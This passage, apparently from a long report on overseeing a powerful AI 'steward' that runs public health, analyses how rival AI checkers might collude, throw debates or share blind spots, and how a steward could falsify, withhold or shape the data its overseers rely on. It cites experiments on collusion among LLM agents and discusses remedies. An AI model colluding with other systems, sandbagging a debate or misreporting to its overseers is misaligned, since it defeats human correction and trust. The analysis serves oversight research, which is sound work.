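In explicit collusion, the two systems agree, through messages or some other signal, that the rival will hold back criticism. In tacit coordination, they make no agreement, but each learns from the other's conduct that it benefits from being mild. For example, the steward might protect the budget of a rival that didn't challenge last year's baseline. In shared error, neither system withholds anything, but both make the same mistake. For example, both may have learned from the same books that health ministries respond slowly to new diseases, and the books may be wrong.

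In each case, the judge sees two systems that accept the figure of 5.0 million. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes this problem in panels of AI evaluators, where an error shared by all the members shifts their average score without causing disagreement.

Even a modest chance of such silence weakens the evidence. In the earlier example, silence from a rival that finds 90% of serious errors lowered the chance of an error in the baseline from 50% to about 9%. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that collusion or a shared mistake would keep the rival silent about an error. Its silence then lowers the chance only to about 27%. The calculation is the same for either cause, but the remedies differ. Rewarding a rival more for objections may break up collusion, but it won't help the rival detect a mistake that it shares.

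### Drexler's case that overseers can prevent collusion

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could safely use AI systems far more capable than themselves, even untrustworthy ones, by having them check one another. He restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. It depends on arranging six features of the situation:

| Feature | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
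|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The scheme survives | The scheme fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | A few controlled channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the arrangement | Everyone has it | Little of it is shared |

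A steward that defends its baseline against the same rival at a public hearing every year is in a good position to collude with it. There are only two systems, they meet repeatedly, each can see what the other did last time, and both know the rules. Overseers could change most of these conditions by using ten rivals from different developers, giving each a separate part of the disease model, preventing contact between them, and starting each year with fresh copies that have no memory of the previous one.

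Some of these precautions would make the rivals worse at their job. A rival with no memory of earlier hearings can't notice that the steward has changed its definition of an outbreak. Drexler also had in mind systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own in the world. That could describe the rivals, but not a steward that has been running public health for ten years.

Critics also argued that copies of one system might cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. They added that models from different companies learn from much the same text, and that it's hard to control what systems communicate to each other once they work over the internet. Drexler answered that such examples show only that some arrangements would fail, while he claims that others would work. He accepted that overseers should often treat several copies as a single source of information. His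 logic is sound, but overseers can't use it to determine whether their own arrangement would work.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied that Drexler's precautions would not hold against very capable systems. If twenty systems are much smarter than people and would all benefit from cooperating with one another, he expects them to find a way. They may not need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others think and cooperate if it expects them to do the same. People can't join such a deal because they can't predict the systems well enough to know which ones would keep to it.

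Yudkowsky allowed an exception for two systems with exactly opposite goals, but doubted that present training methods could produce such goals. He also accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but questioned how useful they would be against stronger ones.

The opposing hope is that systems with different goals have no more reason to side with each other than with people. *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* describes this hope, though its title suggests the opposite. AI systems that don't share our goals probably don't share one another's either, and people choose the situations in which the systems meet. For instance, overseers could offer a rival more for exposing the steward than it would gain by staying silent.

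Whether this works depends on who can make the better offer. In most imagined cases of collusion, the AI systems have little to give each other until they have seized power. A steward already runs much of civilization, so it can reward a friendly rival immediately.

On an intermediate view, large and varied groups could resist collusion, but the players in a two-player debate would almost certainly collude as they became superintelligent. Suppose rivals would benefit from staying silent, but each has a 10% chance of speaking up anyway. A single rival stays silent 90% of the time. Twenty rivals that decide independently all stay silent only about 12% of the time. If the twenty are copies that always make the same decision, they all stay silent 90% of the time.

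One defector is enough only if it can prove its point. If the dispute is about an assumption nobody can check, the judge sees nineteen systems against one and may well side with the nineteen.

### When a zero-sum reward leaves room for a deal

Debate is supposed to prevent collusion by making one side's gain the other side's loss. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that debate works only if the debaters really are opposed, and that two colluding debaters would in effect form a single agent with some other aim.

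Suppose the winner of a debate gains 1 unit and the loser loses 1. If the two systems care about nothing else, no deal can benefit both. Now suppose the rival also wants AI systems to keep running public health and values this at 5 units. Exposing the steward's error would create a 50% chance that people hand the work back to the old ministries, an expected loss of 2.5 units for the rival.

| The rival's choice | Result of the debate | Expected loss outside it | Total |
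|---|---|---|---|
| Expose the error | +1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Stay silent | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The rival does better by losing on purpose, even though the reward is still zero-sum and the steward hasn't asked it to. Exposing the error is better for the rival only if the difference between winning and losing, here 2 units, is greater than the expected loss outside the debate. Doubling the stakes would be enough in this case, since exposing the error would then give the rival −0.5 and silence would give it −2. But overseers don't know how much the rival cares about outcomes outside the debate, so they can't tell how high the stakes need to be.

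A competitor's system has an outside interest of this kind, since it gains when people think well of government by AI. A system trained purely to win debates may have no such interest, but training on a zero-sum reward doesn't guarantee that the system ends up valuing only that reward. If looking for errors takes a lot of computing power, two systems that meet every year could also both save computing power by trading perfunctory objections.

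The steward could also pay rivals directly for their silence. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled an employer who relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it, and the worker can bribe the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the employer has to pay the supervisor at least as much for damaging evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it.

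If keeping its inflated baseline is worth 10 units to the steward, it could bribe the rival with up to that much, so overseers would have to offer the rival about 10 for proof of the error. An employer can often afford such a reward, but overseers may not be able to match what the right to govern is worth to a steward, especially one that controls the public budget. Making bribes hard to deliver would reduce the reward needed. If the steward can repay the rival only through indirect favours that lose 80% of their value, a reward of just over 2 units is enough. That is a strong reason to keep the rival's money and computing power out of the steward's control.

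### What present-day agents do

Experiments with current systems test whether AI agents collude when they get the chance, though they can't settle what superintelligent ones would do. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret advantage in two four-player games, a card game about bluffing and a game about harvesting a shared resource. The advantage was either a private channel to one other player or secret advice for the pair, and the offer described it as unfair to everyone else. Ten of the twelve models accepted both kinds at least 98% of the time.

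Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every such offer. When the offer was worded neutrally and didn't mention the unfairness, they accepted the same tools in about half of cases or more, depending on the tool. Four newer models also accepted the neutral offer. A refusal may therefore show how a model responds to the word "unfair" more than whether it would join an alliance.

An alliance formed only if the chosen partner agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice, but 97% of the time it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. That fits Drexler's view that variety hinders collusion. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling players to maximise their scores, GPT-4.1's acceptance of secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the private channel. The eight open models' behaviour didn't change.

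These agents used an advantage that researchers gave them, which is easier than arranging one themselves. The card game was purely competitive, but two players could gain at the expense of the other two. A contest between two players has no third party to exploit. Adding rivals makes it less likely that all of them stay silent, but it also gives each one more potential partners. For example, three rivals could agree to attack a fourth whose baseline makes the other three look bad.

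*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that pricing agents running on DeepSeek-R1 in simulated markets tended towards tacit collusion even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also push the agents towards either collusion or fierce competition, and another language model that read the agents' written reasoning couldn't detect which way they had been pushed. A judge who reads a rival's written reasoning might therefore find nothing suspicious.

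Firms all profit when they keep prices high, so a pricing game rewards collusion in a way that a two-player debate doesn't. The game resembles a situation where a competitor hopes to share power with the steward. Real markets are also messier than the simulation, although the researchers think some features of real markets, such as steady demand and familiar competitors, would make collusion easier.

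*When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) warns that debaters copied from one cooperative model may agree merely out of politeness when they should be arguing. Overseers can probably train this politeness out of a rival more easily than they can remove a real incentive to stay silent.

### Borrowing remedies from human institutions

People have fought cartels for centuries. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts anti-collusion methods into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and considers how each might apply to AI.

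Offering leniency to the first cartel member that confesses gives each member a strong reason to report the others before they report it. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for fixing prices. MAN avoided its entire fine, about 1.2 billion euros, because it had revealed the cartel. Overseers could promise that the first AI system to disclose an arrangement keeps its position while the others lose theirs. A rival that held back criticism of the steward without any agreement has no arrangement to disclose, but it could disclose the errors it found and never reported.

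Auctioneers often prefer sealed bids because a cartel can't immediately see and punish a member that breaks the deal. Rivals could submit their own baselines under seal before the steward publishes, then raise objections to the steward's figure afterwards. New entrants can also disrupt collusion. France's three mobile operators all avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012. Some agencies regularly rotate staff so that nobody grows too close to the firms they regulate, and overseers could replace rivals and judges for the same reason.

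In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, described by Idowu and colleagues, penalising pricing agents for charging more than the market average greatly reduced collusion, and a large enough penalty nearly eliminated it. A similar rule would be dangerous for baselines, because penalising rivals whose figures are close to the steward's would punish them for agreeing when the steward is right. The unsolved problems Idowu and colleagues list include telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation and stopping developers from slightly altering a penalised system and bringing it back as a new one.

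To separate unwillingness from inability, overseers could show the rival the same flawed baseline in two separate sessions, once as the steward's work and once as the work of an unknown system. A rival that reports the flaw only in the anonymous version was probably holding back. If it misses the flaw both times, it may be unable to see it. A capable rival might recognise the steward's work even when it is anonymous, in which case the test fails.

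### Better models make more similar mistakes

Every remedy so far depends on some rival knowing about the error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often models make the same mistake. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some matches must come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone, but pairs of more accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

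Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes overlapped more among more capable models. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. Their measure discounts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will mostly agree even if their mistakes have nothing in common.

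Overseers want a rival about as capable as the steward, but the closer a rival comes to the steward's capability, the more likely it is to have the same blind spots.

An AI judge may share the errors of the systems it judges. Kim and colleagues showed that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In Goel and colleagues' tests, all nine AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. If the steward, the rival and the judge all underestimate the old health ministries, the dispute will end quickly with the wrong answer.

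### How many independent rivals a group is worth

The closest evidence on estimating uncertain events comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. Each error was the model's probability of yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters.

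The 0.77 correlation partly reflects luck, which Spiro doesn't separate from shared mistakes. If two forecasters both correctly say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss and the correlation is 1, although neither has made a mistake. But much of the models' error was avoidable, since their mean squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the people on the forecasting site.

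Statisticians have a formula for how much correlation costs. Suppose *k* rivals are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. Averaging their estimates leaves a fraction *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of a single rival's error variance. Adding rivals shrinks the second term but never touches the first. The group is therefore worth as much as this number of independent rivals:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

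With three rivals and *r* = 0.77, the formula gives 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. Spiro's figure is about 1.3, which is the limit the formula approaches as the number of rivals grows (1 ÷ 0.77).

| Correlation of errors | 3 rivals | 10 rivals | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 (typical of human forecasters) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

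Suppose one rival's estimate of the disease baseline is typically off by 0.5 million deaths. The average of three independent estimates would be off by about 0.29 million. If the rivals' errors had a correlation of 0.77, the average of three estimates would be off by 0.46 million, and the average of a thousand by 0.44 million.

The 0.56 in the table comes from newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but they tended to be wrong on the same comparisons, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

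Unanimous agreement among rival AI systems is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. People disagree about many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. People are likely to disagree about counterfactual baselines too, so some apparent errors there may also be defensible.

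### Averaging and discussion

A baseline is a numerical estimate, and the most relevant test of such estimates is in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions whose answers people can only roughly work out. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which every copy of the model shares, and a remainder specific to that answer. The shared part accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors.

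Averaging thirty copies of one model therefore reduced its error by only 1.7% in the typical case. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Convergence in this experiment was almost no evidence of accuracy, though a judge who watched rivals narrow their range from 3 to 6 million down to 4.9 to 5.1 million might reasonably think they had learned something.

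All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the typical crossover at about 2 million. If rivals share this pattern and build a world baseline by adding up estimates for thousands of small districts, they could all end up too high. The models also tended to guess too high overall. An error that is equal on every question doesn't affect the correlation, so the formula above doesn't account for it. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the overall bias by adjusting the estimates against questions with known answers, but the errors specific to each question remained.

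The models in this test had at most 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they answered without looking anything up. A capable rival with disease records would do much better. Even among such rivals, though, averaging and discussion can't remove an error that every participant starts with.

The judge doesn't have to average the rivals' answers, however. If each of three rivals has a 40% chance of missing the steward's double-counted pathogen, the chance that all three miss it is 6.4% if they are independent and 40% if their blind spots are identical. If their blind spots only partly overlap, the chance falls in between. Unlike in a dispute over assumptions, a rival that can point to the double count needs no majority, so even one that differs only slightly from the others may be worth having.

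### What diversity can repair

Choosing rivals from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three Gemini models. On Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on one and 7 on the other. Using several companies may still be worthwhile to prevent collusion, since they have different owners and interests.

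A different architecture may not make models' mistakes more varied either, according to a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues that included models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual design. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, retraining the same model from a different random starting point helped less than switching to a different model. Two such versions had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24.

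Adding weak models to a panel of strong ones can make its errors less correlated without making its verdicts more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the group from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for the best three models alone. The formula for counting independent judges assumes that all of them are equally accurate, so adding a coin toss would raise the count even though it would not improve the panel's judgment.

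Training data may be the deeper problem. Spiro compared the models' average bias on five topics with that of human forecasters from before ChatGPT's release and found a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that the models absorbed people's mistakes. If so, a rival trained on different writing by the same civilization would make many of the same mistakes, as would a panel of human experts.

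Using different methods is more likely to help. One rival could read the literature, another could fit a statistical model to death records, and a third could sample animal viruses to see how often new ones infect people. Errors in laboratory sampling have little to do with errors in the literature. The benefit would be smaller if all three rivals depended on records that the steward keeps.

Overseers can use the old forecasts that test rivals' skill to measure how different the rivals are, too. They should first discard rivals that do badly, then choose those whose remaining errors overlap least. Errors that even the best forecasters made shouldn't count against any rival, since they may have been bad luck.

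If everything written about health ministries underestimates how well they would have coped with a wave of new pathogens, all the rival AIs may accept a high baseline in good faith, and no past forecast would reveal the mistake.

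## Rivals that rely on data the steward controls

Rivals may also agree on a false baseline because they all work from the same misleading data. A steward that runs public health probably runs the laboratories, the death registers and the vaccine supply, so nearly everything a rival knows about the steward's ten years in office could come from the steward. An honest and capable rival could then check the baseline of 5.0 million carefully and confirm it even if it was false.

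### Four ways to control the data

The steward can decide what to measure. Suppose laboratories tested 10,000 samples a year for new pathogens before the steward took office and found 5, while the steward tests 30,000 and finds 15. New pathogens are no more common than before, but a rival that sees only the findings will conclude that they are emerging three times as fast. It can correct the mistake only if somebody recorded the number of tests.

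The steward can also alter records. The rival estimated 3.4 million deaths by extending an earlier decline, from about 5.1 million deaths a year to 4.2 million over ten years. If the steward changes the 5.1 million to 3.5 million and adjusts the years in between, deaths appear to have risen by 20% in that decade. Using the same method, the rival then gets 5.0 million. With the same access, the steward could also lower the recorded figure of 3.0 million deaths in year ten, which neither side has disputed.

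A steward that leaves every record intact can still choose which ones to release. Suppose the old health ministries faced 60 outbreaks and failed to contain 20. The steward publishes 25 case files, including all 20 failures. Every file is genuine, but the ministries seem to have failed 80% of the time when the true figure is 33%. A rival that doesn't know how many files exist can't show that any are missing.

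Finally, the steward can shape the events that produce the data. In the earlier comparison of regions, annual deaths per 100,000 people fell by 20 where the steward governed and by 8 elsewhere, so the steward got credit for 12. If it delays vaccine shipments to the other regions and deaths there don't fall at all, its credit rises to 20. An independent count of deaths would confirm every number, so the rival has to find out about the delayed shipments to see that the credit is inflated.

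### What a judge has to find out independently

Checking a calculation doesn't reveal problems in the data it used. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* about a client who pays a company to train a model. Cryptography can prove that the company ran the agreed program, but not that it used sound data. The halving search has the same limitation, and would confirm that 5.0 million follows from the altered registers.

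Goldwasser and colleagues show how a client with a little data can safely use much more data from a party it doesn't trust. The client needs some labelled samples, which are cases together with their correct answers. Applied to the disease dispute, their simplest protocol would go like this:

1. The judge's inspectors visit 148 randomly chosen villages and record whether anyone there died of infectious disease last year.
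2. The judge adds 9,852 other randomly chosen villages and shuffles the list.
3. The steward answers the same question for all 10,000.
4. The judge compares the steward's answers with the inspectors' findings in the 148 villages. A single mismatch means rejecting everything. Otherwise, the judge uses all 10,000 answers.

If the steward falsifies a share *f* of its answers, its chance of escaping *k* hidden checks is at most (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 148 checks, a steward that falsifies 2.5% of its answers escapes about 2.4% of the time. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the list, so the judge could ask about a million villages and still need only 148 visits.

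The protocol works only if the steward can't tell which villages the inspectors visited. If it knows all of them, it can answer truthfully about those villages and falsify every other answer without risk. If it learns of only 74 visits, its chance of escaping detection rises to about 15%, and if it learns of 133, to about 68%. Keeping the visits secret could be difficult if the inspectors travel on the steward's trains and send their results over its network.

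The protocol also assumes that honest answers are always right. If 1% of an honest steward's answers contain clerical errors, 148 checks will turn up at least one about 77% of the time, and the judge will then reject good data. A practical version would have to tolerate a few mismatches and use more checks. Goldwasser and colleagues also found problems for which checking an answer takes nearly as much data as working it out from scratch.

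A rival doesn't remove the need for independent data. In the refereed learning method for choosing between two models, the judge can look up the truth in any chosen case and how common each case is. Canetti and colleagues proved that both kinds of access are necessary. If either is missing, the judge needs a number of samples proportional to 1/η, where η is the extra error the judge is willing to accept, so a judge who wants almost no extra error needs a very large number of samples.

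To see why, suppose the two disease models disagree only about districts where a new virus has just appeared, which make up one case in 10,000. One model is right in all of these districts and the other is wrong. The judge receives randomly chosen records and can't ask for a particular one. The dishonest party can behave exactly as an honest party would if its model were correct, so the judge can't learn from the arguments which model is right until a record from one of these districts turns up. With 1,000 records, the chance of seeing one is about 10%.

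Now suppose the judge can look up the truth in any district but doesn't know how often different kinds of case occur. The steward's model is wrong about floods and the rival's is wrong about droughts, and the judge has confirmed both errors. The better model is the one whose error comes up less often. If one of these disasters accounts for one case in 10,000 and the other never happens, the judge again needs thousands of random cases to find out which one happens. A steward that decides where to measure can keep everyone else from learning how often each disaster occurs.

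Both results hold even if the rival is honest and knows the truth. A rival that depends on the steward's data is in a worse position. In the one-check version of refereed learning, the judge sends someone to a village only when the two parties' answers differ. If the rival gets its answers from the steward's register, the two parties' answers never differ and the judge never sends anyone.

### Official figures tested against lights and prices

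The practical evidence comes from human institutions and applies to AI stewards by inference. Governments publish the growth figures that voters and investors use to judge them, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested these figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the light.

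According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used Freedom House ratings to distinguish democracies from autocracies. For the same increase in night-time light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so they would report a true rate of 2% as 2.7%.

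Differences in economic structure and level of development, which could make autocracies produce less light for the same growth, did not account for the gap. In an earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez also found that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, namely in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. This makes manipulation the most likely explanation, although an average across many countries can't show that any particular government lied.

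In Argentina, the independent evidence came from supermarket websites. Many people suspected that the government had been manipulating inflation figures since it intervened in the national statistics institute in January 2007. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, used software that recorded every price on the websites of large supermarkets each day from October 2007 to March 2011. He did this in Argentina and four other Latin American countries, and compared the results with official figures for the same types of goods:

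| Country | Annual inflation from online prices | Official annual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Inflation calculated from online prices also matched average official inflation in Brazil and Colombia, so the method probably did not cause the gap in Argentina. The choice of shop or goods did not explain the gap either, since it remained when Cavallo used a second supermarket with richer customers, only goods under price controls, or 45 basic foods matched to the official list.

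Some obvious checks would have missed the problem. Argentina's official inflation rose and fell at about the same times as the online figure, so a test that looked only at the pattern would have found nothing wrong. Other official statistics were calculated from the same prices, so they were wrong too. Using the online prices instead, Cavallo estimated the poverty rate in early 2011 at 25.9% rather than the official 9.9%, and annual economic growth at 0.5% rather than 10%. A rival that compared official inflation with official poverty might have found them consistent. In the same way, a steward's false death register would affect its figures for life expectancy, vaccine effectiveness and hospital demand.

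Cavallo exposed the error with an index that was only partly independent of the government. It covered only food, drink and household products, which made up about half of Argentina's official basket, and it used the government's own weights for each category. The gap of nearly 12 percentage points was large enough to show up anyway, but a similarly limited check might miss an error of 0.2 million in the disease baseline.

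Both studies used places with trustworthy figures as a baseline. Martinez compared autocracies with democracies, and Cavallo compared Argentina with its neighbours. If one steward keeps the records everywhere and exaggerates by the same amount everywhere, no place can serve as a baseline. Overseers could instead use the years before the steward took office, but only if someone had already been collecting independent data.

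### Claimants who supplied their own baselines

The growth and inflation cases show how an interested party can distort a record of what happened. Forest carbon credits are closer to the steward's situation because they depend on a counterfactual. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide removed or kept out of the atmosphere. Under a scheme called REDD+, a project that protects a forest earns credits for the difference between actual deforestation and a baseline forecast of deforestation without the project. The project's developers choose the baseline, often by extrapolating from past deforestation.

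*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, by West, Börner and colleagues, examined 12 projects. Mongabay's *REDD+ carbon and deforestation cuts in Amazon overestimated* (2020) explains that the baselines did not properly account for the Brazilian government's success in reducing forest loss. The projects therefore claimed credit for an improvement that was happening anyway, as the steward would if it ignored the earlier 2% decline in deaths.

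Brazil's change of policy was unusual, so West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, looked at 27 projects in six other countries. Using the synthetic control method, they combined several unprotected areas for each site into a comparison forest that had lost trees at a similar rate before the project began. They used that forest's later tree loss as the baseline.

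Only six of the 26 sites that could be evaluated showed evidence of reduced deforestation, and the reductions were generally smaller than the projects claimed. Eighteen projects had published enough information to compare the developers' baselines with those based on comparison forests. Their developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. Measured against the comparison forests, only 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, probably represented real reductions. The independent data came from deforestation in places the developers didn't run.

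The certifier Verra, in its review of such studies, objected to a similar comparison by journalists because it issues credits for the reductions projects deliver rather than those developers predict. That is a fair objection to the 89 million figure, but the 18 projects had issued 62 million credits by November 2021, and 5.5 million is only about 9% of that. Delivered reductions also depend on a baseline, so the dispute remains. Another study that West and colleagues discuss found a significant average reduction in deforestation, from 0.4% to 0.2% a year, but this was still much less than the projects claimed.

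West and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: developers may have extended alarming past trends in good faith, baselines fixed for ten years may have been unable to adapt, or some developers may have inflated baselines to sell more credits. West (2025), in *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits*, argues that flexible rules have left ample room for manipulation, although some studies have found credible projects. A judge can correct the number without knowing the developer's motive.

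In an electricity case, the party making the claim changed the events themselves. Grid operators sometimes pay customers to use less power during an emergency than a baseline, which is an estimate of what they would otherwise have used. The US grid operator PJM allowed one method that based this estimate on the customer's consumption just before the emergency. If a stadium normally uses 8 megawatts and cuts to 4, it has saved 4. If it first switches on enough equipment to use 10, then cuts to 4, it gets credit for 6 under this method.

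The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes a case at the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore, whose owner took part in PJM's programme through a company called Enerwise. Staff testified that Enerwise had told them to turn on everything they could before an event. They turned on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment in the hours before a test in 2009, and raised consumption before three emergencies in 2010.

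The electricity meters were accurate, so checking them would have revealed nothing false. On September 24, 2010, people in Baltimore noticed that the lights were on when the Orioles had no game and told PJM. PJM refused to use the inflated baseline for the three emergencies, so the trick brought in no extra money. Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty and spend $500,000 on better metering and automatic controls. It accepted the facts without admitting or denying that it had broken the rules.

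Enerwise had also promised savings from two backup generators that couldn't reliably run at the same time. The rules let it schedule its own test, so it sent an engineer to bypass a sensor for the day, passed, and had the sensor restored afterwards. FERC's staff identified $20,726 in unjust profits from this promise. A steward that knows when an inspection is coming could similarly send its best doctors to the inspected hospital for the day.

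Another company, CES, faced accusations similar to those against Enerwise. According to FERC (2013), enforcement staff alleged that CES had planned a fraudulent scheme to inflate the baseline of a paper mill in Rumford, Maine.

### AI evaluators who need permission

Outside evaluators of AI systems already depend on the companies they examine. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, and OpenAI agreed on five business days for evaluating OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio disclosed that it received four and had to reduce the scope of its work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

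In a report quoted by NPR, METR said that access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." It also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company employees and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff. METR said it takes no other payment from the companies and controls its own research methods.

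The companies can also influence what evaluators publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. This doesn't show that Anthropic removed anything important, but readers who see only the published version can't check whether it did.

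In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. A rival that needs the steward's permission to see next year's records has the same reason to soften its criticism of this year's baseline, even without a bribe or an agreement.

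Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators closer access. Anthropic says its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, will be able to watch training and talk to staff much as an employee could. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking AI companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to give those groups full control over what they publish. In September 2026 California passed laws creating standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators, but NPR found no law that required outside evaluations.

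Evaluators have an advantage over the steward's rivals because, once they have access to a model, they can run it to produce new data, although the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A rival can't rerun the past ten years, so if the steward never collected a piece of evidence or has destroyed it, later access may not recover it.

### Keeping some evidence out of the steward's hands

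Each of the main remedies deals with only part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it can expose or prevent | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Gaps and false entries in whatever they measure | Events the steward has shaped |
| Records committed in advance | Later changes to old records | Entries that were false from the start |
| Random inspection | Widespread falsification | A few important false entries |
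| Data rights | Selective release | Records nobody made |

Independent sensors don't have to duplicate the steward's whole system. Cavallo's index shows that a cheap, partial measure can expose a large error. For infectious disease, independent laboratories could sample sewage in a few hundred towns, and survey teams could ask households about recent deaths. Independent teams should also sample animal viruses, because deaths alone are weak evidence of how fast new pathogens would have emerged without the steward.

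Overseers could protect old records by publishing hashes of the death registers before the steward takes office and leaving full copies with several institutions. If the steward later changed 5.1 million deaths to 3.5 million, someone would notice. Publishing a hash of each day's new entries would protect later records too, but a hash can't show whether an entry was true when the registrar made it.

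Committing to a baseline in advance is harder. The forest projects fixed theirs for ten years, which prevented both later manipulation and useful corrections. West and colleagues prefer to recalculate baselines from what happens in comparison areas, so that a region-wide change also changes the baseline. But they warn that someone could damage those areas to make a project look better, and that suitable areas may eventually run out. Government agencies could set the baselines instead, but that wouldn't help if the steward ran the agencies.

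Overseers could make comparison regions harder to sabotage by keeping secret which ones will count. Suppose they leave 40 regions to the old health ministries and randomly choose ten of them for the comparison. A steward that delays vaccines to ten of the 40 regions will, on average, affect only 2.5 of the chosen ones. To be sure of affecting all ten, it would have to delay vaccines to all 40, which would be harder to hide. The overseers could publish a hash of the list at the start and reveal the list once the results are in, so that they couldn't secretly change it either.

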